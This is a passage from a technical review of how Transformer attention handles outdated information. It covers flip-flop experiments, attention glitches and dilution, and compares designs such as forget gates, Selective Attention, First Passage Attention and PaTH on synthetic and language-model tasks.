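Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more networks with different seeds. Five got every test answer right. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, averaging 97.7%. That is well above the 80% a network can get by ignoring the right steps but never forgetting. Still, if errors are independent, a network that gets 97.7% of answers right completes only 79% of ten-step strings without a mistake.

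The researchers tested all 20 networks for the same gates by changing "store" to "ignore" in the keys and changing the register in the query. Three of the five perfect networks reached 100% on both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the imperfect ones failed, and in the worst case the swap changed the answer only 49% of the time. In many runs, the training loss dropped sharply just as these test scores rose, which suggests that the gate appeared quite suddenly.

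This is evidence that networks with the gate tend to be more accurate, but the link is imperfect. Two of the five perfect networks did not pass both tests as readily. The tests also detect only one arrangement of the gate, so a network that carried the instruction in its values instead of its keys could have a working gate and still fail.

All the strings had ten steps and the same mix of instructions as in training. Traylor and colleagues did not test whether the gate would keep working under other conditions, and they noted that similar Transformers had trouble with such changes on the flip-flop task.

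### The flip-flop experiment

In the flip-flop task, each "read" must return the latest written bit. Liu and colleagues trained Transformers on strings of 512 tokens, or 256 pairs of an instruction and a bit. They tested each network on three sets of strings of the same length:

| Test strings | Share of "ignore" | Writes per string, on average | Reads in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
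| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

Any of the sparse and dense strings could appear in training, but they contain many situations that are rare in training strings. The standard training run used 160,000 strings with about four million reads. The latest write would be more than 100 instructions back in only about 70 of those reads, compared with about a quarter of the reads in the sparse test set.

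The standard network had six layers and 19 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times. In total they trained more than 10,000 Transformers, including at least 25 for each change they tried to the design or training method. Apart from a few runs that failed to converge, the networks made no errors on strings like those in training. On sparse and dense strings they were mostly right but made scattered errors, which the researchers call "attention glitches".

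The number of errors varied greatly between seeds, from none in some runs to many in others. Changing either the starting weights or the order of the training strings was enough to change the result. Even within a single run, errors on the sparse strings rose and fell long after the error on ordinary strings had settled at zero. A researcher who tested only on ordinary strings therefore couldn't tell a good network from a bad one.

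Liu and colleagues considered whether the networks relied only on the most recent tokens. Such a network would do little better than guessing on the sparse strings, where the Transformers did much better, and would have no trouble with the dense ones.

After a twentieth of the training, a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on the sparse or dense strings in any of 100 runs. If a network makes no errors in 353,875 sparse reads, its true error rate on such reads is probably below one in 100,000.

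### What reduced the errors

| Change | Effect on the Transformers |
|---|---|
| Training on a mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings | Far fewer errors, and none in 6 of 25 runs |
| More training on ordinary strings | Fewer errors on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| More layers, more heads or longer vectors | No consistent trend |
| Strong dropout on the token vectors | About 100 times fewer errors on sparse strings |
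| Attention sharpening | About ten times fewer errors |
| Fixed instead of trained position vectors | Fewer errors on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |

Dropout sets random entries of a vector, here half of them, to zero during training so that the network cannot depend on any single entry. Attention sharpening adds a penalty to the training loss when a head spreads its attention widely. One such penalty is the entropy, −Σ a·ln a, where a is the weight on each token. It is 0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.06 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

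Liu and colleagues found it extremely hard to reduce both kinds of error reliably at once. Their best results came from tuning dropout, position vectors and sharpening together, but those networks still made some errors. Training on the mixture worked much better than anything else, but it also made the test easier, since sparse and dense strings were no longer unusual, so it does not show that the networks would cope with another unfamiliar mix. A success rate of 6 in 25 is also well short of the LSTM's 100 in 100, even though the LSTM had trained only on ordinary strings.

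### Dilution

One possible cause of the errors is dilution, in which many low-scoring distractors together crowd out the right item. Suppose that the right item's score (its logit, before the softmax) is 5 higher than that of every distractor. Its exponential is then e^5, or about 148, times theirs, and against n distractors its weight is 148 / (148 + n):

| Distractors | Weight on the right item with a lead of 5 | Lead needed to keep 94% |
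|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 60% | 7.3 |
| 500 | 23% | 8.9 |
| 5,000 | 3% | 11.2 |

The lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of distractors, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows for the general case. A trained network cannot increase its leads without limit, because the size of its weights and vectors restricts how far apart two scores can be. If scores always lie between −σ and σ, the largest possible lead is 2σ. From this, Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the attention that any single token can get in a string of T tokens:

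largest weight ≤ e^(2σ) / (e^(2σ) + T − 1)

With σ = 3 and T = 512, the limit is 44%. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows.

A network can counteract dilution by dividing all its scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the softmax, which increases every lead. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), the best fixed temperature for lookups in tables of 8 cards failed on tables of 48 or more. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

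But a low weight does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. With 500 distractors and a lead of 5, the right bit gets 23% of the weight and the ignored bits share the other 77%. If half of the ignored bits are 0 and half are 1, the right value still gets about 61%. For the wrong value to win, it would have to outnumber the right one by more than 148 among the 500 ignored bits, which is practically impossible if the bits are random. The network can also give ignored bits a value vector that contributes nothing to the answer. Dilution then only weakens the signal, and a later normalisation step can restore it, as Liu and colleagues point out.

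Dilution also explains little of the difference between ordinary and sparse strings. Both have 512 tokens, and the number of ignored bits rises only from about 200 to about 250. With a lead of 5, that would lower the weight on the right bit from about 42% to 37%. Dilution could do more harm on dense strings, where the right bit competes with more than 100 written bits, most of them outdated. The network cannot discard all written bits, since the right answer is one of them.

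### Finding the latest write

Choosing the latest write is a separate difficulty. Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer with two layers and one head per layer can do the flip-flop task, so the errors do not come from a lack of capacity. In their construction, the first layer marks every bit that follows a "write". In slightly simplified form, the second layer then gives the bit at position j the score

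score(j) = L × [bit j was written] + b × j

where the bracket is 1 for a written bit and 0 for an ignored one. L favours written bits over ignored ones, and b favours later positions over earlier ones. The two can conflict. If b is too small, an older write gets almost as much attention as the latest. If b is too large compared with L, a recent ignored bit can outscore a write from long before.

Suppose that training produces b = 0.25 and L = 50. In ordinary strings, writes are on average 20 tokens apart, so the latest write typically leads the one before it by 5. That lead is enough for nearly every training string, but this network would fail on both unusual kinds.

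In a dense string, the network might have to complete `w 0 w 0 w 0 w 1 r`. The writes are only two tokens apart, so the latest leads the previous one by just 0.5. Relative to the final 1, the three 0s have weights of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. These add up to 1.20, which outweighs the 1, so the network answers 0. A read directly after four consecutive writes, where the last differs from the other three, would occur about 50 times in the four million training reads, but about once in every 200 reads in the dense test.

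In a sparse string, the advantage of a later position grows to 50 after 200 tokens, or 100 instructions, which cancels the advantage of being a written bit. Over any longer gap, the network attends to the latest ignored bit instead of the written one.

The network would need b = 2.5 to have a lead of 5 over a write two tokens earlier, and L above 1,200 to also find a write at the beginning of a 512-token string. Such values are possible, but gradient descent pushes only weakly toward them because smaller ones already give the right answer on almost every training string. This example uses invented values and one simple form of the score, and the trained networks spread the work over many heads. Still, it shows how a network could be perfect on ordinary strings and make errors on both sparse and dense ones.

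Liu and colleagues saw attention move in this way in a one-layer network trained on 500-symbol strings. They gave it a string of 834 symbols with only two writes, both near the beginning. At early positions the network attended to the latest write, but at later positions its attention drifted to recent symbols that were not writes.

Sharper attention does not solve this problem, because it only adds weight to whichever item already scores highest. Some of the sharpened networks put nearly all their attention on the wrong write, in one case the first in the string. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may favour early positions because every later position can attend to them.

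### Evidence from different position schemes

If position is the main difficulty, the pattern of errors should depend on how a network represents it. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, repeated the flip-flop experiment with small Transformers that differed in this respect, using four seeds for each. Below are the percentages of test strings that the networks got entirely right:

| How the network represents position | As in training | Dense | Sparse |
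|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| A trained vector for each position | 100 | 27 | 91 |
| A trained adjustment to the score for each distance | 100 | 41 | 70 |
| Rotary encoding | 100 | 100 | 73 |

Rotary encoding, which is common in large language models, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so how well a query matches a key depends on the distance between them.

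Networks without position information handled long gaps almost perfectly but failed when there were many writes to choose from. Networks with rotary encoding had the opposite problem. Both kinds faced just as many ignored bits in the sparse strings, so dilution cannot be the main reason the rotary networks failed on them.

The figures exaggerate the contrast, because a dense string contains more than 100 reads and counts as correct only if every read is correct. If errors are independent, getting 0.15% of strings right corresponds to getting about 94% of individual reads right, and the 73% for rotary encoding on sparse strings corresponds to about 91%. For networks with an adjustment for each distance, the standard deviation across seeds on dense strings was 47 points, so some runs must have been nearly perfect and others close to zero.

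*Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the failure without position information. It covers Transformers that have no position encoding and store numbers with a fixed number of digits. Such a network can find the first write in a string of any length, because one layer can mark every position that has a write somewhere before it, which leaves the first write as the only write without a mark. To find the latest write this way, the network would have to mark the writes that have another write after them, but a token has no access to later tokens. Jerad and colleagues show that, with ordinary soft attention, these networks cannot locate the latest write in general, and suggest this as an explanation for the flip-flop errors. The result applies directly only to networks without position encoding, and most of the networks that Liu and colleagues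 trained had one.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, provide another way to separate distance from the number of distractors, since they also tested longer strings. They scored only the last read in each string, where guessing gets 50%, and averaged three runs. Their ordinary Transformer used a variant of rotary encoding:

| String length | Dense | 80% "ignore" | Sparse |
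|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 89.8% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 99.9% | 83.9% |

The Transformer was almost perfect on strings of 1,024 tokens with 80% "ignore" instructions, but wrong about one time in ten on sparse strings of 512. The longer strings had more ignored bits, about 410 compared with about 250, so the distance to the latest write evidently mattered more than the number of distractors.

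Changes to the attention mechanism can remove the conflict between content and position. Opper and colleagues' proposed design got every string right in all three test sets, and *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that two layers of another new design are enough for the task.

### Flip-flops inside larger tasks

Liu and colleagues chose the flip-flop because many longer computations contain it. For example, a person adding two numbers by hand carries a 0 or a 1 from column to column. If the two digits in a column add to 10 or more, the carry becomes 1, and if they add to 8 or less, it becomes 0. If they add to 9, the old carry passes on unchanged. The first two cases are writes, and the third works like an "ignore". A network that loses track of the carry in a long run of columns that add to 9 gets the sum wrong. In May 2023, GPT-4 made mistakes adding 16-digit numbers in examples the researchers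 picked to illustrate the problem.

They also tested language models on flip-flops in plain English. "Alice turns the light on" (or "off") was a write, "Bob eats a banana" (or "an apple") was a distractor, and the model had to complete "The light is turned". Each model first received one short example. The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-2, a Pythia model and GPT-NeoX-20B on 500 strings of each length. Larger models did better, but all got worse as the strings grew longer.

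GPT-4 received an explanation of the original task, with w, i and r, and answered correctly on strings of up to 400 symbols. On a string of 1,000 symbols, it interpreted the letters as "white", "ink" and "read" and described a drawing device. This error differs from choosing the wrong write, because GPT-4 was no longer doing the task.

From these results, Liu and colleagues conjecture that attention glitches cause some of the "hallucinations" in which a language model contradicts its own input. They did not trace a real model's error to a faulty attention head, and they describe doing so as far beyond the scope of their work. The tests show that errors increased with length in early language models, which were much weaker than those of 2026. They do not show that the mechanism was the same as in the small networks.

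### Why the LSTM is perfect here but fails the Ignore task

The LSTM's perfect score on flip-flops seems to conflict with the results of Jayram and colleagues. Their LSTM scored 50.9% on the Ignore task at length 1,000, no better than guessing, although it had about 40 times as many parameters. Both tasks require a network to leave out distractors, but they differ in how much it has to remember:

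| | Flip-flop | Ignore task at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To be held in memory | 1 bit | Thousands of bits |
| Longest strings in training | As long as the test strings | About a 55th as long |
| Memory cells in the LSTM | 128 | 1,536 |

In the flip-flop task, a longer gap only means that the network has to hold the same bit for longer, and a single cell is enough for this. If the cell's forget gate stays at 0.999 between writes, 60% of the stored value is left after 510 tokens, and the network needs only the sign of that value to recover the bit.

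In the Ignore task at length 1,000, by contrast, the LSTM has to fit about 4,000 bits into its fixed-size state if half of the items are distractors.

Lack of room is not the whole explanation, because the same LSTM scored only 56.1% at length 100. Even all 100 items would take only 800 bits, about half a bit per cell. But the LSTM had trained on strings of at most 18 items, so it had never had to store a longer list. The LSTM in the flip-flop experiment avoids this difficulty because it never has to remember more than one bit.

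## Gates and masks added to attention

In a plain Transformer, no later token can lower the score of an outdated one. Most of the designs in this section change that by adding a term b to the score before the softmax:

score(t,s) = q_t·k_s / √d + b(t,s)

Here t is the position that attends and s is the earlier token. Setting b to −2.3 cuts a token's weight to a tenth before the softmax rescales the weights. The designs differ mainly in what b can depend on.

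### Forget gates on the scores

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, took the forget gate from recurrent networks. Each head computes a gate for every token, and b is the sum of the gates' logarithms from just after token s up to position t:

f_u = σ(w_f·x_u + b_f)

b(t,s) = log f_(s+1) + log f_(s+2) + … + log f_t

Adding the logarithms of the gates is equivalent to multiplying the gates, so gates of 0.9, 0.5 and 1 leave a token with 45% of its weight. An LSTM's forget gates shrink the content of a cell in the same way, but the gates in attention leave the token's key and value unchanged in memory. The softmax also rescales the weights, so an old token loses influence only if there are newer tokens to attend to.

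The gates can resolve the conflict between content and position that arises in plain attention on the flip-flop task. If the gate drops to 0.0067 at every "write" instruction and stays near 1 everywhere else, it puts the attention logit of the latest written bit about 5 above that of the one before it. This gap is about the same whether the two are 2 tokens apart or 200, and a long run of ignored bits doesn't close it. Because the gates can only reduce the weight of older tokens, they also encode order, so the network needs no other position encoding.

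Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on about 48 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384 tokens. The Forgetting Transformer predicted text better than a standard Transformer, both within that length and beyond it. Despite its preference for recent tokens, it also found nearly every "needle", a fact hidden in a long text, within the training length, where recurrent models such as Mamba-2 did poorly. Some heads learned gates that confined them to nearby text, while others kept their gates open across the whole context. Retrieval beyond the training length was less reliable. It varied with the learning rate, and more training often made it worse.

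A forget gate can discard everything before a certain point, but its main limit is that it cannot discard one recent token and keep the older ones. In the formula, every gate after two tokens multiplies both of their weights by the same factor, so later gates cannot change the ratio between them.

### Expiry dates and newest-first attention

An earlier design, Expire-Span, gives each token its own lifespan. *Not All Memories are Created Equal* (2021) tests it on constructed tasks in which stored items have to expire. In its simplest form, token s gets a lifespan e_s, and the network can read the token at step t only if t − s is at most e_s. A recent token can therefore disappear before an older one. But the network sets the lifespan when the token arrives, so it can't adjust it in response to a later correction.

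Stick-breaking attention replaces the softmax. The network goes through the earlier tokens from newest to oldest, and each takes a share of the weight that is left:

a(t,s) = β(t,s) × Π_(s<u<t) (1 − β(t,u))

where β(t,s) is the sigmoid of the usual score. If the newest match takes 99%, all older ones together get at most 1%. This makes "the latest token that matches" easy to find without a position encoding. *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (2024) reports that models with 350 million parameters handled longer texts than those in training better than models with other position methods did, although the software was less efficient than the best code for ordinary attention. The preference for the newest match is fixed, however, so a match that has been cancelled still gets its share first.

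### A gate on what a head contributes

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the scores alone and put a gate on the result:

output_t = σ(W_g·x_t) × Σ_s a(t,s) v_s

Softmax weights sum to 1, so an attention head must put weight on some tokens even when none are relevant. Trained models often put this weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. If a gate scales the head's output by a value near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

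This design has had the largest published tests of any in this section. Qiu and colleagues trained variants of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and compared them. About 2.5 billion of the parameters are active for any one token. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Variant | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
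|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| Four more expert subnetworks | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8% |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| One gate per entry of each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| The same, with gate values limited to 0.5–1 | 201 million | 5.900 | 60.1% |

The last row suggests that a gate's ability to close matters, since a gate that could never go below one half gave only about half the improvement in perplexity. The unrestricted gates averaged 0.12, and the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

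Qiu and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the gate on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13 and nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the training loss. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the gated model scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and the ungated one 79.5%. When the researchers stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8% at that length and the ungated one 31.7%. They suspect that the ungated model depended on its attention sink, which did not adapt to the stretched positions, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

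The gate doesn't help a network drop one outdated token. If a head reads a mixture of three blood-pressure values, the gate scales the whole mixture and leaves the proportions unchanged. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) likewise says that a query-dependent gate lets a head abstain but cannot filter the individual values it reads. Wang trained models of 10 to 350 million parameters with separate mechanisms for abstention and filtering. Almost all of the benefit came from abstention in the smallest models, but filtering contributed about as much as abstention in the largest. Wang used three seeds per model, so the estimates for the largest size are rough.

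### Tokens that mark earlier ones

*Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) introduces Selective Attention, which lets a later token lower the score of a particular earlier token. The method is designed for cases where the later token shows that the earlier one is irrelevant or misleading.

Their method reuses the scores of one existing head. If token u gives token s a positive score in that head, the score becomes a mark S(u,s) against s. Negative scores count as 0. The marks add up, and the network subtracts the total in every head of the layer:

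b(t,s) = −Σ_(s<u<t) S(u,s)

The sum stops before t, so a token's marks affect only the tokens after it. A token can therefore read an old item one last time and mark it as finished in the same step. No token can mark itself or the first token of the text. The method adds no parameters.

Leviathan and colleagues tested it on variable assignment, a task much like the updated key–value lists. After `y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?` the answer is 3. If each assignment marks the previous one to the same variable, only the latest stays unmarked. They trained small three-layer networks on strings of 128 assignments to three variables, with 1,000 possible values. The network with marks got every answer right within 1,000 training steps, when the standard network was at 26%. Both were perfect by the end of training, at 65,536 steps. They then tested the trained networks on strings with only two possible values,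 where guessing would get 50%. The standard network fell to 70%, and the network with marks stayed at 100%.

The marks also appear in ordinary text. In one example, the name "Barack Obama" is split into three tokens, "bar", "ack" and "obama", and the last token marks the first two, whose separate meanings no longer matter. In a copying task, the network kept the whole string until copying started, then marked each item after copying it. Jayram and colleagues meant their Forget task to encourage this behaviour.

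Language models with Selective Attention predicted text about as well as standard ones with twice as many attention heads. Leviathan and colleagues did not test models with much more than a billion parameters or add the method to an already trained model.

### The deepest later dip

Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, uses a running total in place of marks. (Yuxuan Liu is not one of the researchers who introduced the flip-flop task.) Each token changes the total W by an amount that the network computes from that token, up or down. The value of W when a token arrives is the token's level. As long as W stays at or above that level, the token keeps its full score. If W falls below it, the score drops in proportion to the deepest fall:

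b(t,s) = −β × max(0, W_s − lowest value of W after s, up to t)

Here β is a learned strength. In the full design, the network can also shift a token's level or reduce W for a single step, without changing the running total.

Liu's example is a backspace key. Someone types c, a and t, deletes the t, and types r. A letter adds 1 to W, and the delete key subtracts 1:

| Token | W | Lowest later W | Fall below its level |
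|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| t | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| delete | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| r | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Only t has lost anything. To see the effect on attention, suppose as Liu does that each letter has a score of 2, that the delete token and the final query token have −2, and that β is 4. For comparison, let the forget gate be 0.1 at the delete token, and let Selective Attention put a mark of 4 on t. The final query then spreads its attention like this:

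| Design | c | a | t | r | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Forget gate | 7% | 7% | 7% | 75% | 3% |
| Selective Attention or First Passage Attention | 33% | 33% | 1% | 33% | 1% |

The forget gate lowers *c* and *a* exactly as much as *t*. With a smaller gate value, the network would lose the whole word except for the *r*.

The two successful designs differ when the user presses delete twice. In First Passage Attention, W falls from 3 to 2 and then to 1, so t and a lose their scores and c survives. Each deletion removes the most recent remaining letter. In Selective Attention, the second delete token would have to mark a, but its comparison with each letter in that layer does not indicate that t has already been deleted.

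A stack is the wrong structure for some updates. After `x=1; y=2; x=3`, the network should drop the first x and keep y. A fall in W that removes an older token also removes every newer token with a level at least as high, so removing the first x would remove y too. To keep y, the network would need the adjustable levels or a separate head for each variable.

### Choosing which tokens survive

Liu tested these differences on puzzles with r tokens called keys. After every key except the last comes either "up, down" or "down, up". A key followed by "up, down" survives, and one followed by "down, up" does not. The last key always survives. Each network had a single attention layer with queries and keys of only four numbers, and Liu trained its attention weights directly. A run counted as a success if the network ranked all surviving keys above all others on at least 90% of the strings. These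 are the successes out of 15 seeds:

| One-layer network | 6 keys | 10 keys | 14 keys | 18 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention, rotary encoding | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stick-breaking attention | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective Attention | 15 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| First Passage Attention | 15 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The forget gates fail because "up, down" and "down, up" contain the same two tokens. If a gate depends only on its own token, the product of the gates between a key and the end of the string is the same in every puzzle, so the gates carry no information about which keys survive. The final query has to encode the whole pattern instead. Liu proves that this takes queries of at least r − 2 numbers, which is why four numbers are enough for six keys but not for ten.

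With queries of r + 2 numbers, the Forgetting Transformer and plain attention both succeeded on all 15 seeds at 10, 14 and 18 keys. With four layers, they also succeeded on every seed at 14 and 18 keys, the only sizes at which Liu tried deeper networks. With two layers and 18 keys, the Forgetting Transformer succeeded on eight seeds and plain attention on none. Heads in real language models usually have queries of 64 or more numbers and many layers below them, so this limit may not affect them. The experiment shows that a forget gate doesn't perform this kind of selection by itself, so a network has to find another way to do it.

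Liu designed three more puzzles to separate First Passage Attention from Selective Attention. In the first, the right weight for a key depends on the depth of the later dip, which can last one or two steps. First Passage Attention fitted these strings on 13 seeds and Selective Attention on none, because Selective Attention adds up its marks, so a longer dip counts for more. When all dips had the same length, Selective Attention did better, with 15 successes to First Passage Attention's 9.

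In the second puzzle, two heads had to keep opposite sets of keys. Selective Attention failed on every seed because both heads share one set of marks, while First Passage Attention succeeded on 11. A version of Selective Attention with separate marks for each head succeeded on 13, so this weakness is easy to fix. The third puzzle was a stack with items added and removed, as in the backspace example. First Passage Attention learned it on 14 seeds, while the Forgetting Transformer, plain attention and Selective Attention did not learn it on any. Liu draws no conclusion from this comparison, because the other three models used settings from an earlier check and there is no proof that they cannot learn the task.

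Liu derived most of these puzzles from theorems about the new design, so they are better evidence of how the designs differ than of which one is more useful.

### Results on tasks from other researchers

Liu also ran six published tasks on small networks, with one layer for flip-flops and two for the rest. A run succeeded if it reached 99% accuracy. All the designs learned copying and counting on 14 or 15 seeds. The other four tasks gave very different results:

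| Network | Flip-flop | Variable assignment | Recall of fixed pairs | Recall of updated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 15 | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Selective Attention | 15 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Stick-breaking attention | 0 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| First Passage Attention | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

No design did well on everything. In variable assignment, the Forgetting Transformer was perfect even though it cannot remove an individual old value, because a network can look for tokens that match the variable and let the gates favour the newest. Selective Attention did surprisingly badly on a task its inventors had used to demonstrate it. Their networks had three layers instead of two and trained on 2,048 strings at a time, and Liu warns that these smaller experiments are not comparable with the published ones. Still, two successes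 in 15 show that the method doesn't learn the task "easily" in every setting.

The task in the last column most resembles the updated key–value lists that large language models handle poorly. It has 64 keys, while variable assignment has three. Selective Attention succeeded on four seeds and the other networks on none, so the problem remains largely unsolved for networks of this size.

First Passage Attention did worst at recalling fixed pairs. The network reads 16 keys, each followed by its value, and must produce the right value when a key appears again. The values never change. Plain attention learned the task every time, but First Passage Attention failed on all 15 seeds.

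Attention usually solves this task in two steps. In the first layer, each value attends to the key just before it and copies that key's identity. In the second layer, the repeated key attends to the value that carries the same identity. Liu found in trial runs that the first layer of First Passage Attention learned early in training to suppress attention from each value to its own key. The values therefore never copied their keys' identities, and the second layer had none to match. Networks with three and four layers also failed on all four seeds that Liu tried.

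Removing the bias b from the first layer let the two-layer network succeed on all 15 seeds and the deeper networks on both seeds tried, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. However, Liu reports results for the repaired network only on this recall task, and a one-layer network like the one used for flip-flops would have no first-passage mechanism left without that bias. The failure also shows that adding a way to forget carries a general risk, because a network can learn to suppress something before it has learned what it is for.

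### Rewriting keys, and counting only relevant tokens

*PaTH Attention* describes a more selective way to make old keys stop matching. Each new token can change all the earlier keys, but only along one direction w:

new k = k − β × (w·k) × w

Here w has length 1, and β lies between 0 and 2. With β = 0 the key stays the same. With β = 1 it loses its component along w, and values above 1 begin to reverse that component.

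Erasing stored keys in this way could supply the forget gate that plain attention lacks in the reference-back task. Suppose a stored symbol has the key (1, 0) if it belongs to register 0 and (0, 1) if it belongs to register 1. When a new "store" for register 0 arrives with w = (1, 0) and β = 1, the old key (1, 0) becomes (0, 0) and no longer matches, while the key for register 1 stays the same.

The researchers trained one-layer networks on flip-flops and tested them on the usual sparse and dense strings. These are the error rates:

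| One-layer network | As in training | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention, rotary encoding | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

A smaller feature may partly explain PaTH's lead here. PaTH computes w from the current token and the two before it, so at each bit w depends directly on the instruction in front of that bit. In a single layer of standard attention, the key of a bit contains no information about that instruction.

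The Forgetting Transformer's 8.3% seems to contradict its 15 successes in Liu's experiment, which also used one layer. But Liu gave it rotary encoding, which it normally doesn't have. The gate could then cut off everything before the latest "write", and the rotary encoding could favour the oldest remaining bit, which is the written one. Liu's strings were also only 256 tokens long, with the usual 80% of "ignore" instructions. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

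PaTH also did well when the network had to recall an older value of a variable instead of the newest. Two-layer networks with PaTH could recall values from up to three assignments back, while the Forgetting Transformer and stick-breaking attention did poorly. A method that erased each outdated value would fail this test. PaTH can become unstable in the low-precision arithmetic common in training, so the researchers had to keep β from reaching 2.

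Threshold Relative Attention, the design by Opper and colleagues that got every flip-flop string right, first removes every token whose score is zero or less, giving it a weight of exactly zero. It then measures distance by counting only the tokens that remain. If only written bits pass the threshold, the latest is at distance 1 and the one before it at distance 2, however many ignored bits lie between them. A forget gate raised to the power of the distance then favours the latest. Ignored tokens cannot reduce the weight of an old item, as they can in the Forgetting Transformer.

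In the same experiment, a four-layer Forgetting Transformer got every ordinary and dense string right, but only 93.4% of the sparse ones, averaged over four seeds. If errors are independent, it got about 98% of individual reads right. The gap was much larger in a copying test, where the networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 200 to 300 symbols, Threshold Relative Attention copied 98% perfectly and the Forgetting Transformer copied 4%. All these networks were small, with a width of 256.

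### Passkeys in small language models

Liu trained four language models with 110 million parameters on 2.7 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. The models differed only in their attention. The passkey test hides a five-digit number in repeated filler text and asks for it at the end. This tests whether a model can ignore distractors, not whether it can replace outdated information. RULER's 13 tasks are more varied.

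| Model | Passkeys, 3,072–4,096 tokens | Passkeys, 8,192–16,384 tokens | RULER, 8,192 tokens | RULER, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Selective Attention | 11% | 4% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 73% | 20% | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| First Passage Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.2% | 5.1% |

First Passage Attention retrieved all 100 passkeys in each range, up to eight times the training length. But each model was trained only once, and the advantage did not appear in every test. When Liu hid the facts in passages from books instead of repeated filler, First Passage Attention retrieved no more of them than the Forgetting Transformer, within the margin of error.

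The low scores of Selective Attention may be weak evidence of how well its marks work. It and the plain model used rotary position encoding, which often fails beyond the training length, while the other two models used no position encoding. On ordinary text at the training length, Selective Attention came a close second to First Passage Attention.

The trained First Passage model mostly used its new ability as a forget gate would. In the typical head, only 0.3% of earlier tokens kept nearly their full score. In 125 of the 144 heads, the surviving tokens were nearly always an unbroken run of the most recent ones, which a forget gate can also produce. Liu found that forcing every head to keep only such runs raised the model's loss by 0.03, while removing the bias altogether raised it by 5.0. The smaller rise appeared in all 12 text samples, so the extra selectivity helps slightly with ordinary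 text.

### Deleting tokens from memory

In the Forgetting Transformer, Selective Attention and First Passage Attention, a token's b can only fall as more tokens arrive. Once b is low enough, the software can permanently delete that token's key and value from that layer or head. Later tokens' vectors can still contain information copied from the token before it was deleted.

Leviathan and colleagues gave each layer a fixed number of slots and, whenever a layer was full, deleted the token that later tokens had masked the most. With a context of 2,048 tokens, the model needed one-eighth as much attention memory as a standard Transformer to perform equally well. When they also penalised memory use during training, it needed 1/47 as much.

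Liu deleted every token whose b had fallen below −10. First Passage Attention kept 26% of its keys at 8,192 tokens, with almost no increase in loss, and still found every passkey. The Forgetting Transformer kept 7%, but its loss rose by about 0.02.

Wertheimer, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Pruning Transformer*, argue that forget gates are too crude because they make all stored tokens fade at the same rate, so the network keeps little more than a window of recent text. Their Universal Attention computes a separate rate of fading for each pair of tokens by combining a gate from the newer token, a gate from the older one, and the similarity of their keys. If any of the three is zero, the older token doesn't fade. A new value for a variable could therefore displace the old value, whose key is similar, without affecting unrelated tokens. In a billion-parameter model, this reduced the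 stored keys and values by a factor of more than 10, and by a factor of 25 at 16,000 tokens. The model also did better on other tasks than comparable models that kept everything.

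## Forgetting in layers with a fixed-size memory

An attention layer can keep every old token, though it may delete some to save memory. A recurrent layer eventually has to discard information, because its state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten. The newer recurrent layers in language models, known as linear-attention or state-space layers, train faster than an LSTM and usually have much larger states, but those states still fill up eventually.

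### How a fixed-size memory fills up

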